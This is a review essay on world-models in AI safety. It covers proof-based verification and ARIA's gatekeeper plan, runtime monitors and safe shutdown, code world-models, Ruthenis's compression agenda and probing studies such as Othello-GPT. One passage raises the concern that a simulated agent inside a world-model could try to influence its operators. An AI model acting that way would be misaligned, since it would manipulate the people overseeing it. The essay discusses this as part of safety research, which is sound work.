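The specification is often the hardest of the three to write. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of options, from asking a pool of human judges to encoding everything that people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as "the vehicle stays in its lane", fall between these two. Engineers already write such rules for many controllers.

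One definition of harm, proposed as a starting point, adds two things to a causal model: a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. If a robot spills tea on someone when it could have waited, the definition counts this as harm, as expected. Whether the robot harms someone by failing to fetch their medicine depends on whether the default includes having the medicine, which the designer has to decide.

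Verifiers also vary in strength. The weakest give no numerical assurance, and stronger ones use standard tests or automated searches for inputs that cause failure. Dalrymple and colleagues count three kinds as strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee: a search that reports how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and a proof of such a limit that is short enough for a person to follow. A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm the proof, so people don't necessarily have to read it. AI systems could therefore search for proofs without anyone having to trust those systems.

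### How explicit the world-model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world-models on a scale by how much safety each would provide if somebody built it successfully:

| Level | World-model | What this could mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | The designers trained the robot only in dry, single-storey flats |
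| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans | The generator has to take an engineer's model of wheel friction seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if a machine wrote them | Engineers read every equation about slipping |
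| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A proof derives the range of slips from the mechanics of wheels and floors |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | No motor command exceeds the limit, whatever the room is like |

Level 0 has no world-model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and level 5 has none because the guarantee doesn't depend on any assumptions. Few properties that people care about can reach level 5, because most concern what happens in the world. One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating its sensors very strictly and modelling the people around it more loosely.

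Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics. For systems that deal directly with the economy or with human users, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write accurate enough models unaided. One alternative is to have language models write the programs and people audit them. Another is to learn a probability distribution over many possible theories of the world. If T is a theory and D is the data, Bayes' rule gives

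P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

so a theory gains weight if it predicted the data well and was plausible to begin with. Suppose the robot has only ever driven on dry floors. One theory says that its wheels slip 20% of the time on any floor, and another says that slipping gets worse when the floor is wet. Both fit the data, so a learner that picks one could be confidently wrong in a wet kitchen. A learner that keeps both can tell that it doesn't know what will happen there, and the robot can stay out.

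Nobody can do this calculation exactly for even moderately rich theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe approximations in which a neural network learns to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability. These approximations should become more accurate with more computing power, and sampling can estimate the remaining error.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a related system called Scientist AI with other colleagues in 2025. It would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions, both with explicit uncertainty. It would pursue no goals in the world. People could use it to estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Its world-model would be only partly written down. A person could read the individual theories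 if they came in a readable form, but a trained network would determine the weight on each.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such tools described in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out. Its programme director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does.

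The revised plan moves £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says this is because AI had progressed faster than the programme expected when it wrote the first plan. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Neither reason is evidence against the mathematics. But ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, and the programme ends in late 2027, so it will test the full scheme less directly than originally planned.

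Much of the work concerns a common language for models. Engineers already have good notations for particular kinds of system, such as differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random steps. A model of the robot needs several at once, because its battery drains continuously, its doors are open or shut, its wheels slip at random, and the people around it do things that nobody can assign probabilities to. ARIA wants a language in which specialists can write each part in a suitable notation and then combine the parts into one model that a proof can cover. The researchers are basing it on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL. The programme is still working towards this language, and the thesis doesn't include a finished version.

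Specifications in this language could set limits such as the highest acceptable probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme would store certificates like V alongside the models they apply to. For a complicated system, nobody may be able to find a suitable V by hand, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. A separate checker tests whether the network meets the required conditions and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample to use in the next attempt. Nobody has to work out what the network's internal units represent, because the conditions concern only the values it assigns to states.

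Ammann also wants tools that compare incoming observations with the model while a system is running. Over 50 moves, the robot's model predicts about 10 slips. On the wet floor there would be about 20. If the model were right, a count that high would occur in only about one run in a thousand, so a monitor could detect that the model is wrong. But on the wet floor, robots that start five steps from the stairs and fall do so after 25 moves on average, so a monitor that waited for such strong evidence would often be too late.

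Once the problem is detected, the system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, whose controller can't safely be switched off. They suggest approving some systems only for a limited time, after which the systems must pass verification again or shut down safely. The time limit also makes the proof easier, because it has to cover fewer steps.

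As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For the robot, people could leave the algebra to a checker, but they would still have to decide whether 20% is the right figure for slips and whether 0.1% is an acceptable risk. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases. People also have to establish that a proof applies to the actual system. If a manufacturer changes the robot's controller after verification, the proof remains correct for the original robot but doesn't cover the changed one.

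Software is a sensible place to start. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA used formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles. Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attempts to break in, including on a helicopter with people aboard. This approach has been limited because the work of proof grows quickly with the size of the system, but ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that work. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, Ammann expects that proofs may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would show that a model's parts don't contradict one another, but not that they describe the world.

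### What "verified" means in OpenWorld

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* presents OpenWorld, a system in which a language model writes the world-model as a program. OpenWorld's developers tested it themselves, mostly on small worlds they designed, but the paper is precise about what its checks establish.

A person first declares the world. This means listing the variables that make up its state, the possible actions and the starting state, and writing the rules in plain language. The person also declares invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. The language model then writes the transition function as a program. OpenWorld accepts the program if it passes these checks:

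- The code must parse and have the required inputs and outputs.
- It must run in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, on a set of test states without breaking any invariant.
- Optionally, a second language model compares it with the written rules and looks for mistakes.

One of the test worlds represents a software team. Shipping a feature shortens the backlog and adds "technical debt", which means shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later. Shipping then adds one bug for every four units of debt, rounded down. Other actions fix bugs or reduce the debt. A reader can compare each line of the accepted program with these rules.

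Suppose the language model had written "every five units of debt" by mistake. The program would still parse, run and never produce a negative number of bugs. If the declared invariants covered only properties like that, it would pass every check except perhaps the optional one. The paper acknowledges that acceptance shows only that a program is consistent with the invariants on the tested states, not that it matches the true dynamics. In one experiment with a small language model, the checks accepted every program, although none was right in every branch of the rules. "Verified" is therefore a much weaker claim here than in Guaranteed Safe AI, where a verifier has to prove something about every case the model covers.

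To check whether accepted programs were correct, the researchers compared them with hand-written versions. On three worlds, programs from a larger language model matched these exactly in all 24 trial runs of 20 steps. Someone modelling a new domain wouldn't have a hand-written version, so the researchers also tried generating the program several times and looking for disagreements. Across 900 comparisons, going with the majority caught every error with no false alarms. This method would fail if most of the programs misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

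OpenWorld works only where someone can write down the rules and describe the state as a list of named variables, such as counts, prices or positions. It doesn't build models from camera images, and it becomes less reliable as more rules interact. Much of its accuracy also comes from the written rules. When the language model had to infer the rules of the software world from 1,000 recorded steps, its program got 43% of the test cases right, compared with 100% when it had the written rules. Two models from other families did no better. The recorded actions were random and rarely built up enough debt to show how debt causes bugs.

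A learner that could choose its own actions did better. It found the right rule among 108 candidates in about 11 steps on average by deliberately building up debt. Random actions failed to identify the rule in two of the five test cases. But the list of candidates included all five true rules from the start, and real domains don't come with such a list.

In a made-up world like this one, the rules are true by definition, so a program that implements them exactly also describes the world exactly. The rules written for a real inventory or hospital ward can be wrong, and a program that runs them exactly will reproduce any mistakes. The paper measured one form of this problem by training a language model on examples from 256 simulated medical specialties and testing it on specialties it hadn't seen. With correct labels, the model diagnosed 35% of cases correctly. Accuracy fell as the researchers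 replaced more of the labels with plausible wrong diagnoses, reaching 19% when all of them were wrong. Guessing from how common each disease was would have scored 23%.

### Finding a readable model by compression

OpenWorld needs a person to supply the rules. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) proposes a way to discover them while keeping the result readable to people. Ruthenis, an independent researcher, doubts that anyone will solve the full problem of aligning advanced AI in time. He wants to build a world-model with no agent attached and use its contents to make progress on problems such as understanding neural networks or enhancing human intelligence.

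Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated things. We can hold only a few items in mind at once, yet we understand economies and living bodies by dividing them into parts, learning each part, and then seeing how the parts fit together. He infers that the world itself has a structure that can be learned in steps, each simple once the earlier ones are learned. He takes this from work on "natural abstractions", the idea that the parts of a system are roughly independent once you know its high-level state.

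Such a structure would also be a very short description of the world, because it would record each shared fact only once. Suppose a thousand photographs show the same chair, and a full description of the chair takes 10,000 bits. Repeating that description for every photograph would take 10 million bits, while giving it once and adding 50 bits per photograph for the chair's position would take 60,000. Ruthenis concludes that a powerful enough program for compressing varied data would have to discover the chair, along with much else about the world.

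Neural networks may find similar structure, but in a form that people can't read. Ruthenis proposes measuring the length of a description in a language that people already know, such as Python. The compressor might produce a shorter description in a language of its own, but it would first have to define that language in Python, and the definition would count towards the total. If it used a large neural network to define the language, every one of the network's parameters would add to the length. The shortest description should therefore be a chain of short definitions that a person can follow from Python onwards. Ruthenis compares reading the result to learning new physics from a textbook while finding one's way around a huge codebase.

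A short program isn't always a clear one. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce notoriously obscure programs. Ruthenis expects some of this obscurity but hopes practical adjustments will reduce it. Finding the program is a bigger difficulty. He argues that making it readable adds only a fixed amount to its length, because a program in one general-purpose language can be translated into another by adding an interpreter of fixed length. But this doesn't limit the work of finding a short program, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case. His argument for feasibility relies mainly on the human brain, which seems to build a model of this kind with reasonable resources. The brain is an imperfect precedent for a readable model, though, since people follow grammatical rules that they can't state. Ruthenis accepts that parts of our world-models may be open only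 to intuition, and considers the rest readable enough.

He divides the task into three subproblems, whose status he described in September 2025:

| Subproblem | What has to be solved | Stated status |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Given many samples of low-level variables, find the high-level thing they make up, such as a cell from its molecules | Well-developed theory; appears highly tractable |
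| "Truesight" | Recognise a known abstraction when it appears in different variables, such as the same chair on a different part of the retina | Solid conceptual understanding, but not yet formalised |
| Dataset-assembly | Divide raw data into samples that share a structure, so that learning can begin | Only preliminary ideas |

Dataset-assembly is necessary because the other two subproblems depend on each other. To learn what a chair is, the system needs many samples of chairs, but it must already recognise chairs to pick out those samples. Dataset-assembly would get the rest of the agenda started, but it is the least developed part. Ruthenis nevertheless thinks the whole project could take three to five years, or at any rate less than a decade.

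One of several objections in the comments was that a good world-model needs an agent to build it, because there is no end to what could be learned, and only a learner with wants and interests can decide what to ignore. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could learn more about them than any human ever has. Ruthenis replied that the human operator would supply the wants, that people can choose the data, and that a model can store simple concepts and combine them when needed, as we can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored that concept.

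Another commenter works on program induction, the field that tries to learn programs from data. He thought the plan would require a revolution in that field, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Researchers there have used neural networks and layered representations for years, and he couldn't see what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis answered that a problem can look impossible with one set of tools and be easy with another, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have looked impossible to horse-breeders. When the commenter asked which new tools he meant, Ruthenis preferred to answer in private, so the objection remains unresolved in the public discussion.

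Another objection is that a model without an agent attached may still contain agents. People shape much of the world, so predicting the world means predicting them, and a detailed simulation of a clever agent might try to influence whoever is running it. Ruthenis considers this one of the main dangers. He suggests leaving agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology, and otherwise using abstract summaries of them. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove the traces of agents from observations without making the model unreliable.

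Someone else cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors have to be more complex, and concluded that a model couldn't be both very powerful and easy to interpret. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing can still have parts that people understand one at a time. Wikipedia, for example, is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, but readers can look up what they need. This answers the theorem, which sets a minimum on total complexity but doesn't restrict how that complexity is organised. Whether a compressor would organise its model as conveniently as an encyclopaedia depends on Ruthenis's original claim about the structure of the world.

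## The case for training first and reading the model out

The training-first approach relies on a network to learn a good world-model that nobody prescribed. The main reason to expect this is that training a network to predict rewards accurate models. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) draws a precise version of this argument from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what optimal prediction requires. Suppose two histories imply the same next symbol but different symbols later on. A predictor that treats them alike will get the next symbol right but make a mistake later, because it has lost the distinction it needs. A network that reads one symbol at a time, carries a memory forward and predicts optimally must therefore distinguish all histories that imply different futures.

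A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols at every step, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens inside one. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test. Real networks also don't predict optimally, and training doesn't reward them for representing facts that never affect the data.

There is a practical argument too. Developers build the most capable AI systems by training networks on data, and nobody has written an explicit model of comparable breadth. Anyone who wants assurance about these systems has to examine what training produced.

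Reading a network can also expose mistakes in the specification. If a network predicts well but a probe can't find the designer's variable, the network may have found a shortcut, or the designer may have described the variable in the wrong terms, as happened in experiments on the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In 2022, researchers disagreed about whether networks trained to continue sequences learn anything beyond "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello because anyone can compute the true state of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change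 colour, so the colour of a square can change many times during a game.

The network, Othello-GPT, was a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per position. It trained to predict the next move from lists of squares in the order of play, without a board, colours or rules. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Another version, meant to rule out memorised games, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

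The researchers then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against about 26% on the untrained network, so they weren't simply computing the board themselves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the network's internal board to find out whether the network used it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and repeated the adjustment at later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared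 with 2.68 when the unedited predictions were scored against the altered boards. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that legal play can't produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so memorised positions don't explain the result.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black or white.

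| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let r be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is the product r × p. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, wr + vp + k. When r and p are equal, the disc is black, so w + v + k = 1 and −w − v + k = 1, which give k = 1. When they differ, the disc is white, and the same step gives k = −1, so no choice of weights works for both cases. A probe that distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colours would score about 76%, close to the linear probe's score.

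The relative description suits the task because one rule for legal moves then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information forward from earlier positions) that attend only to every other move, which supports the relative code without relying on the probe. Edits also became much simpler. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer changed the colour of a disc and left 0.10 errors on average, and a similar addition erased a disc from the board with 0.02 errors. The board doesn't explain everything the network does, since in end games the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board.

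If a designer had specified "black, white or empty" and required a linear probe to recover it, the network would have failed, even though its activations contained the whole board. The designer would have chosen the right variable but described it in a coordinate system the network didn't use. A designer can guard against this by listing in advance which equivalent descriptions count as a match. The list should be short, because the more descriptions an investigator tries, the more likely one is to fit by luck. In this case the edits give some protection, since a lucky fit would not have changed the moves in the right way.

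Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the task with seven language models and found very similar board features in all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on pairs of Othello-like games. One pair had identical rules but scrambled symbols for the squares. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical, but rotating the whole activation space raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions to fit one another gives 0.68, so the freedom to rotate accounts for most of the increase, but not all. Applying one rotation to the activations partway through the network also turned its predictions for one game into nearly perfect predictions for the other.

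### Belief states

An Othello player can work out the board exactly from the moves, but in most environments a predictor can hold only a belief state. Shai and colleagues saw that this allows a stronger test. If experimenters write the hidden Markov model that generates the training data, they can calculate every belief state an ideal observer could reach, and so predict the pattern that should appear in the activations before examining the network.

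Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that goes with its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075. An ideal observer who knows these numbers would hold the following beliefs:

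| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same letters in a different order, so counting letters isn't enough. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next letter does the same to that copy. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

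The researchers trained a small transformer, with 64 activations per position, to predict the next letter. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten letters through it, then used ordinary regression to find the matrix W and offset c that brought Wa + c closest to the belief b, where a stands for the activations. The fractal appeared in the fitted points, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so regression can't produce this fractal from just any set of activations.

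However, Mess3 has a peculiarity that limits what the fit can show. The numbers above imply that

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state 1)

and similarly for the other letters. The beliefs and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell which of them a network represents.

Shai and colleagues therefore used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who comes in partway through doesn't know where each group of three begins. There are 36 possible belief states, and many give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between points in the fitted representation closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). They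 matched distances between next-bit predictions poorly, with an R² of 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next bit.

The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers, so a designer who probed one layer would have concluded that the network lacked the belief state. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a network will represent the beliefs linearly. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without doing so.

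### Larger worlds and larger models

Belief states quickly become too large to store as single points. For five independent parts with three hidden dimensions each, a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from such a world, with each symbol encoding the outputs of all five parts. About 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. A network wide enough to hold the joint belief gave similar results.

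This suggests that designers can specify a complicated world one variable at a time and look for each variable separately. But separate beliefs lose information when the parts remain correlated after each observation. Networks trained on such data still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training. Suppose a robot's uncertainty about which room it is in depends on whether a door is locked. Separate probes for the room and the door could both succeed even if the network did not represent that dependence.

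*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an explanation of how transformers build these patterns, in which it interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

These networks were small and learned from artificial data alone. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six publicly available language models. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, a kind of process the models had never trained on, written as text such as "F Q V F Q". They then fitted probes to the last 5,000 positions. Across 40 processes, 30 of them new, the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the activations contained information about beliefs that could not be recovered from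 the next-letter probabilities.

The models' actual predictions were less impressive. The largest Qwen model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, the intermediate layers contained information that would have supported better predictions than the model made.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode the beliefs from a different sequence. In the later layers, this shifted the predictions to match the new beliefs, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. This is better evidence that the model uses the beliefs than the 2024 experiments provided, since those involved no interventions. But the next-letter probabilities are themselves a linear function of the beliefs, so a change in those probabilities alone could account for the shift. They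 also chose processes that language models predict well and whose belief states form distinctive patterns, so the results may not hold for other processes.

Ordinary text has no known hidden Markov model to compare with a network, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a hidden variable to the text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, which were taken from a sparse autoencoder and arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. A smaller network trained from scratch on this text represented an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49.

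That is far below the scores on artificial data. A control network trained on text where the directions changed in no particular order reached 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring. The two networks scored the same on the stretch of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This supports Jerpelea's explanation of the gap.

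Jerpelea also averaged the network's activations for each of the eight directions. The averages formed a ring at first, but activations just after a change might still carry traces of the neighbouring direction, so Jerpelea repeated the test using only the text before the first change. The ring was no longer obvious, but of all 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a circle, the true order fitted the averages best. The true order did not stand out in the control network. The network had apparently learned something about which directions follow which, and so about the dynamics of the hidden variable as well as its current state.

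### Places, propositions and words

Language models are thought to represent much more than the hidden variables that experimenters plant. Gurnee and Tegmark found in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that the models' activations also encode places and dates linearly. To read out a map, an investigator gives a model place names and fits one weighted sum of the activations for latitude and another for longitude. The map describes fixed facts about the world, unlike an Othello board, which changes with every move.

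Finding that a model represents a location also doesn't show that it has a belief about that location. Suppose probes on a household robot detect the concepts "door", "window" and "shut". They don't show whether the robot represents the door or the window as shut, or whether it believes this, wants it, or is considering what would happen if it were true. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he calls for investigators to read out propositional attitudes, which combine a complete proposition with an attitude such as belief or desire.

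Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a challenge. A thought logger would take a description of a network's computations, and perhaps of its surroundings, and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. For the robot, an entry might be "believes that the door is shut". A more ambitious logger would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it. For people, we have only fragments of such a system, based mostly on behaviour. Investigators have a head start with AI systems because they can inspect all the computations, though Chalmers considers the project far from simple. For checking an intended model, a log would be more useful than a list of active concepts, because someone could compare its entries with written statements about the world.

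Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a method for reading out concepts that a model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) call it the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) explains that the method measures how activations affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize", whether or not the model mentions them.

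Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small body of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, report that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary came out of discussions with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the original report changed partly in response to their questions, so it isn't a fully independent review.

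The lens is attractive for checking a world-model because nobody has to choose a variable and label examples first. It also accounts for cause and effect from the start, unlike an ordinary probe. But it detects content that can affect the model's words, so it could miss a representation that guides behaviour without being ready to be put into words. A concept's absence from the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The lens also produces a list of concepts, which doesn't answer the question about the door and the window.

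### Would a readable world-model be enough?

Before he proposed finding readable models by compression, Ruthenis argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that full access to an advanced AI system's world-model would be enough to align it with what people want, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. The difficulty he wants to solve is that people care about things like other people's welfare, while designers can usually train a system only on measurements that correlate with them. If designers could find the right concept in the world-model, they could direct a system at that concept itself. He suggests several ways to do this:

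- Retrain the original system to aim at the concept.
- Discard everything except the world-model and train a new policy on top of it.
- Write a search procedure by hand that finds plans using the world-model.

The target could be human values, the process by which people work out their values, corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction), or the intended meaning of an instruction. If designers found none of these, they could still study the model for new knowledge.

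Ruthenis gives two main reasons to expect a readable model. First, the natural abstractions idea behind his later agenda implies that different learners should arrive at similar concepts. Second, many parts of an advanced system would need to use the same world-model, so its contents should be in a consistent format. Investigators who worked out that format could read the whole world-model at once instead of decoding one concept at a time. He doesn't expect a system's habits and goals to have a consistent format.

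He also cites the Gooder Regulator theorem. It implies that if a system keeps only a minimal summary of its training data and still acts optimally, the summary must contain everything in the data that affects the choice of action. A self-driving car would have to represent heavy clouds, which make rain likely, but not aeroplanes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will represent a concept its task doesn't require, such as corrigibility.

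Ruthenis admits that the evidence from existing networks is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower changed to match, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model kept its facts about Rome in a single store, the edit would have changed both sets of answers. He suspects that a unified world-model exists but nobody has managed to see it, or that one forms only in more capable systems. Either possibility makes his claim hard to test now. He also separates a world-model's store of concepts from its ability to simulate events, and thinks his arguments apply mainly to the store. Even if he is right, investigators might be able to read a system's concepts without being able to follow its predictions.

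One reader objected that two agents can share a world-model and still want different things. Ruthenis agreed, and said he planned to use the world-model to build or retrain an agent with the right goal, not to assume that good goals would follow from a good world-model. Another reader made the more serious objection that a world-model might describe the same situation in many ways and contain several concepts that all roughly match "human values". Which of these a system learns, and how much weight it gives each, would depend on its training and on how people interpret its parameters. Someone searching an arbitrary finished network might therefore find a plausible concept that was subtly wrong. Ruthenis accepted part of this for human values but expected the other targets to be more definite.

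The Othello experiments show why this objection is hard to dismiss. Nanda and colleagues could confirm that they had found the model's representation of the board because a short program computes the correct board for any game. Nobody has a program that computes human values or the intended meaning of an instruction, so investigators would have no comparable way to choose between candidate representations of them.

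### What people have read out so far

| Kind of content | Best evidence so far | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| State that the inputs determine | Othello boards, with over 99% of squares correct and edits that change the moves | Small networks and a simple game |
| Beliefs about a hidden state | R² up to 0.99 for artificial processes and 0.49 for a variable planted in text | Next-symbol predictions may explain some of the effects of edits |
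| Places and dates | Linear representations in language models | Word counts already contain part of this information |
| Concepts ready for speech | The J-space | May miss content that affects only behaviour |
| Dynamics | The order of the ring in Jerpelea's network | One small experiment, with indirect evidence |
| Whole propositions with attitudes | Chalmers's proposal for thought logging | A research programme, not a result |
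| Human values, corrigibility | Ruthenis's argument that capable systems will represent them | No agreed standard for checking a candidate |

The clearest successes concern states that experimenters could compute for themselves. The evidence on dynamics is much thinner.

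## The case for training a network to a written model

Probes and interventions can reveal that a network lacks the intended model, but they don't supply it. A designer who has a written model can also use these tools during training, by adding a probe's errors or the failures of interchange interventions to the loss. The network still learns from data whatever the designer hasn't specified, such as how to recognise a door in a camera image.

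People can often state how the parts of a problem fit together even when they can't write rules for perception. Training a network to a written model uses that knowledge, which can also make up for gaps in the data. The designer decides in advance which activations should hold which variable, so an investigator knows where to look for each one afterwards. If the written model is wrong, however, training pushes the network towards the mistake.

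### Swapping activations during training

The most direct version is interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced. The designer writes a causal model and assigns each of its internal variables to a group of the network's activations. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a base input and a source input.
2. Make the same interchange intervention in the causal model and in the network.
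3. Take the causal model's output as the target, and adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer.

A small program that adds three numbers shows what this does:

s = x + y

output = s + z

Suppose a network has two internal units, h = x + a·y and k = b·y + z, and outputs h + k. The designer assigns the intermediate sum s = x + y to h. If ordinary training sets both a and b to 0.5, the network outputs the correct total, x + y + z, for every input, but h equals x + 0.5·y instead of s.

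Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 6, 5) as the source. On the source, s is 10, so the program's answer with that value and the base's z is 13. In the network, h is 4 + 3 = 7 on the source and k is 1 + 3 = 4 on the base, so the output is 11 and the squared error is 4. The slopes of that error are

for a: 2 × (11 − 13) × 6 = −24

for b: 2 × (11 − 13) × 2 = −8

because a multiplies the source's y and b multiplies the base's. A step of size 0.01 against these slopes raises a to 0.74 and b to 0.58, and the same swap now gives 12.6.

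Ordinary sums are now slightly wrong, because a and b no longer add up to 1. Training on other pairs corrects this. If the next step uses the same two inputs with their roles reversed, a becomes 0.62 and b becomes 0.22. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy every pair, and then h is exactly x + y. In a larger network, the correction flows back through both runs, so the weights that feed the swapped activations receive two updates, one from each input.

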